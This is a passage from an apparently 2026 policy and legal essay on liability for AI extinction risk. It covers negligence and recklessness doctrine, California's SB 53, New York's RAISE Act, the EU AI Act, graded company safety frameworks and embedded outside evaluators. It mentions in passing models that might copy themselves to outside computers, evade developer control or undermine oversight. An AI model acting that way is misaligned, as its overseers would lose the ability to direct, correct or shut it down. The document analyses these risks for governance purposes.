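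Anthropic has kept its promise to bring in outside evaluators, though it can still cut evidence from their reports, as it did with METR's October assessment. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure slows AI development, but both would help people notice a danger, and a slowdown would need something like them.

The clearest acts of restraint concerned particular models. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI suspended some of its internal work with Astra. In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models it had already released. These measures restricted the use of finished models but did not stop any company from training the next one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after Altman had welcomed the call to slow down. The speed limit that Amodei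 wants was still an outline for a law, although he says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.

### Warnings that don't come true

People have warned about AI for decades and humanity has not gone extinct, which could make each new warning less believable. Research on weather warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But in the 1990s, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign that evacuating for a hurricane that missed made coastal residents of the Carolinas less willing to leave for the next one.

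Some warnings about AI have looked false afterwards. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, sceptics suspected another exaggeration, but that warning proved at least partly justified.

Amodei thinks some earlier warnings did harm. In an essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He wrote that opinion then swung too far the other way, even though real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023.

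Years without an AI catastrophe are evidence against warnings that put a high yearly chance on one. Suppose a person thinks two views equally likely, one that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year and the other that it is 0.1%. Their confidence in the 10% view should fall from 50% to 42% after three years without a catastrophe, and to 26% after ten. People who forecast disaster at such a rate ought to accept this loss of credibility. Most of the warnings, however, were about systems much more powerful than any that existed at the time, and years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are almost no evidence against them.

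So far the public seems to be taking the warnings more seriously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that a researcher may give a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside the industry hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds for its next aircraft. Public concern may not last if the warnings come with dates, as those of Coxon and Marcus Williams did. If governments act and everyone survives, sceptics will be able to call that a false alarm too, and it will be very hard to prove them wrong.

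## When a developer is at fault for not foreseeing the danger

In law, a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while a reckless person notices it and goes ahead anyway. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, treats recklessness as the more serious fault. Under the Code, both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and conduct that falls far below what people can reasonably expect. Civil courts, which award compensation, find negligence much more readily.

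| The developer's state of mind | Likely fault | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Negligence, or none | Whether a reasonable developer would have thought of extinction |
| Dismissal | Negligence, or none | Whether the developer had good reason to put the risk so low |
| Misjudgement | Negligence, or none | Whether a careful developer would have checked this system better |
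| Disregard | Recklessness | Whether anything justified the risk |

A developer that misjudges the danger can also be reckless. If it knows its tests are unreliable and relies on them anyway, it has noticed a risk, even if it believes the system is safe. A developer that disregards the danger might argue that the risk was justified because a more careless rival was about to build the same system.

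### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for a danger they didn't notice. Holly Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know that oxygen can do this, but would have known after reading a medical journal that a good doctor would have read. Smith calls this kind of earlier failure a "benighting act". We might blame the doctor for the injury because of that earlier failure, but luck complicates this. A colleague who skipped the same journal but had no premature patients was just as careless and hurt nobody. Similarly, two AI companies could skip the same test when only one has a dangerous system.

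Gideon Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, doubts that tracing often succeeds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from some earlier wrong for which they are to blame.
3. If they didn't realise that the earlier act was wrong, steps 1 and 2 apply to that act too.
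4. So the chain must end in something they did while knowing it was wrong.

Rosen adds in a 2004 paper that it is very hard to tell when someone has knowingly done wrong, because people usually persuade themselves that what they are doing is all right. An executive might cut the testing budget because they sincerely believe that a delay would let a worse company take the lead. By Rosen's argument, that executive may not be to blame for the dangers that the missing tests would have found.

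George Sher (2009) rejects the first step. In *Who Knew?*, he describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. Trouble at the school makes her forget the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. Most people think she is at fault, even though no earlier decision of hers is to blame. Sher argues that she is at fault because she had the evidence she needed, her forgetting fell below a standard that applied to her, and the lapse came from her own attitudes and traits. Rosen's defenders can reply that nobody chooses to be forgetful. That reply is weaker for a company, which chooses much of its character when it decides whom to hire, what to measure and what to reward.

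Suppose that engineers suspect a new model could copy itself to outside computers. A test would take a week, and the managers cancel it because a bad result would force them to delay the launch. Cancelling the test is a deliberate benighting act. If the managers knew it was wrong, even Rosen's argument allows us to blame them. If they had convinced themselves that the launch was too important to delay, Rosen would excuse them but Sher would not. Sher's answer is more convincing here, because being so ready to believe this was part of what the managers did wrong.

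American courts call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The managers took such a step, but they might have thought there was only a 5% chance that the model could copy itself, which is too low to meet the first requirement. They would still have knowingly taken that risk, so recklessness fits the case better. If nobody at the company had thought of the test, negligence would be the only possible charge.

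### Whether extinction is foreseeable in law

A court deciding a negligence claim considers whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road, and Britain's highest court excused the club because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years. But a small risk can be enough. In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a ship's crew let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire, although this was very unlikely. The judges held the ship's charterer liable because a competent engineer would have known of the slight risk and had no good reason to run it. Courts generally require people to foresee only the kind of harm, not every step that leads to it, so a developer could be at fault without having predicted how an AI would kill anyone.

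The heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so those companies would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen extinction from AI. They would do better to argue that nobody could have foreseen it from the particular model in question. They could also call an expert such as Yann LeCun to testify that the idea is far-fetched. A small company that had only adapted someone else's model would have a stronger defence than they would.

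Even when a risk is foreseeable, a court must still decide which precautions the developer owed. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is owed if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a system has a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. At $13 million a life, close to the value American regulators use, that is about $104 billion, which would justify almost any safety test. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is about $104,000, which might be less than the cost of a week of testing, so the result depends almost entirely on a probability that no court knows how to estimate.

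### Why lawsuits cannot deter extinction

Nobody could sue a developer after human extinction, so the threat of damages cannot deter a developer from causing it, though the fear of dying might. Tan's proposal to make developers liable for unsafe deployment can therefore work only by making them pay for smaller harms. Even a disaster that people survive could cost far more than the company responsible owns.

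In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that when an AI causes a near miss, meaning a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer ran. Suppose the system in the one-in-a-million example has a 10% chance of first causing an accident that ends in court. The damages would have to be about $1 trillion to make the developer bear the full $104 billion of expected loss. Very few companies could pay that, and compulsory insurance, which Weil also proposes, would help only up to the amount insurers could cover. The method also works only after a near miss, and a prepotent system might not cause one.

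### What the rules require developers to look for

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have instead imposed duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
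| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties begin | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No minimum |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

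The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

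Many ways of killing everyone would meet this definition, but it leaves gaps. Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which machines gradually take over the farmland, may involve no single incident. The law also covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover a machine that did nothing but copy itself. And because the risk has to be foreseeable, a developer could argue that it had no duty to assess a danger nobody had thought of.

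A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round oversight. Staff of the California Assembly wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks, and the final version still leaves most of their content, including the thresholds, to the developer. The largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

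Smaller companies that train equally large models must report serious incidents and publish a few facts about each release, such as its supported languages and intended uses. They don't have to assess catastrophic risk, and the section on fines covers only large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need to legislate again.

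The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it that December, the act became mostly a disclosure law like California's, with a new state office to oversee it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted similar legislation.

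Congress could override all three states. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would replace state AI laws with a federal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care could make negligence much easier to establish than SB 53 does.

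The EU's rules come closest to naming the danger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the unstoppability half of prepotence. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, so the Code does more than SB 53 to address unlisted dangers.

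Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that offer their models in the EU must obey the Act wherever they are based, even if they didn't sign the Code. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and it has little authority over a foreign developer that keeps its model off the European market.

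### What the companies have promised

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies' safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. As of that date, the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, had not published a full framework, so they had no detailed public plan for noticing a dangerous model.

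The frameworks approach loss of control differently. Meta's has provisions on it, and Google DeepMind's covers misalignment and internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks whether AI can improve itself, and Anthropic's has thresholds for automated research. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework listed loss of control as a risk and set a limit for it, which required the model to lie less than half the time on one test of honesty. A model could pass that test and still be extremely dangerous, so a company can name a risk without having a useful way to detect it.

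Future of Life Institute reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. SB 53 may encourage this, because it makes a company liable for breaking its own framework but lets the company weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

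The summer 2026 index gave these grades, on a scale from A to F:

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven reviewers set the grades, mostly from public material. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their low marks may reflect their failure to respond. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its reviewers include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, Critch's co-author on prepotent AI, so a sceptic could fairly say the panel was likely to be strict. But even a lenient reader would struggle to find a proven method for controlling superintelligence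 in any of the frameworks.

Poor grades across the industry wouldn't excuse any one company. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned their crews about. The owners pointed out that few tugs carried radios, but the court replied that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

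Companies can also let outsiders look for what they have missed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was done under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though Anthropic removed nothing from it.

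When Anthropic cut evidence from the October assessment, METR was at least free to disclose the cuts and say which conclusions depended on them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

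Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. These limits matter because an employee can mention a problem that an assessor would not have thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that assessors can request conversations with more staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

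Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

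### Foresight or paperwork

A developer can write a risk assessment without establishing that its model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by other evidence, including its own tests of the model after release. Anthropic's conclusion was sound, but its report didn't justify it, and the same report could have been just as reassuring about a dangerous model.

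The next round came closer to foresight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that has misjudged its system needs this kind of second opinion. But METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, which would have been too late for a faster-moving danger.

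Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it, but companies don't make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to seize control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers start by making specific safety claims that outsiders can try to disprove. It also warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

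Even imperfect duties to assess risk correct a bad incentive in the law of fault. If a company tests its model, finds a danger and releases it anyway, the test results are evidence of recklessness, so a company has a reason not to test and to plead ignorance later. Compulsory assessments make that plea much harder for the companies they cover. SB 53's new protections for employees who report a serious danger cover only staff responsible for handling critical safety risks, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

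These duties should work best against unawareness, since a company can't easily write a plan for loss of control without considering it. They do less about dismissal, because a company that thinks the danger is absurd can still copy a rival's framework and file it. If a company disregards the danger, California can fine it for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would help only if people could still switch the model off.
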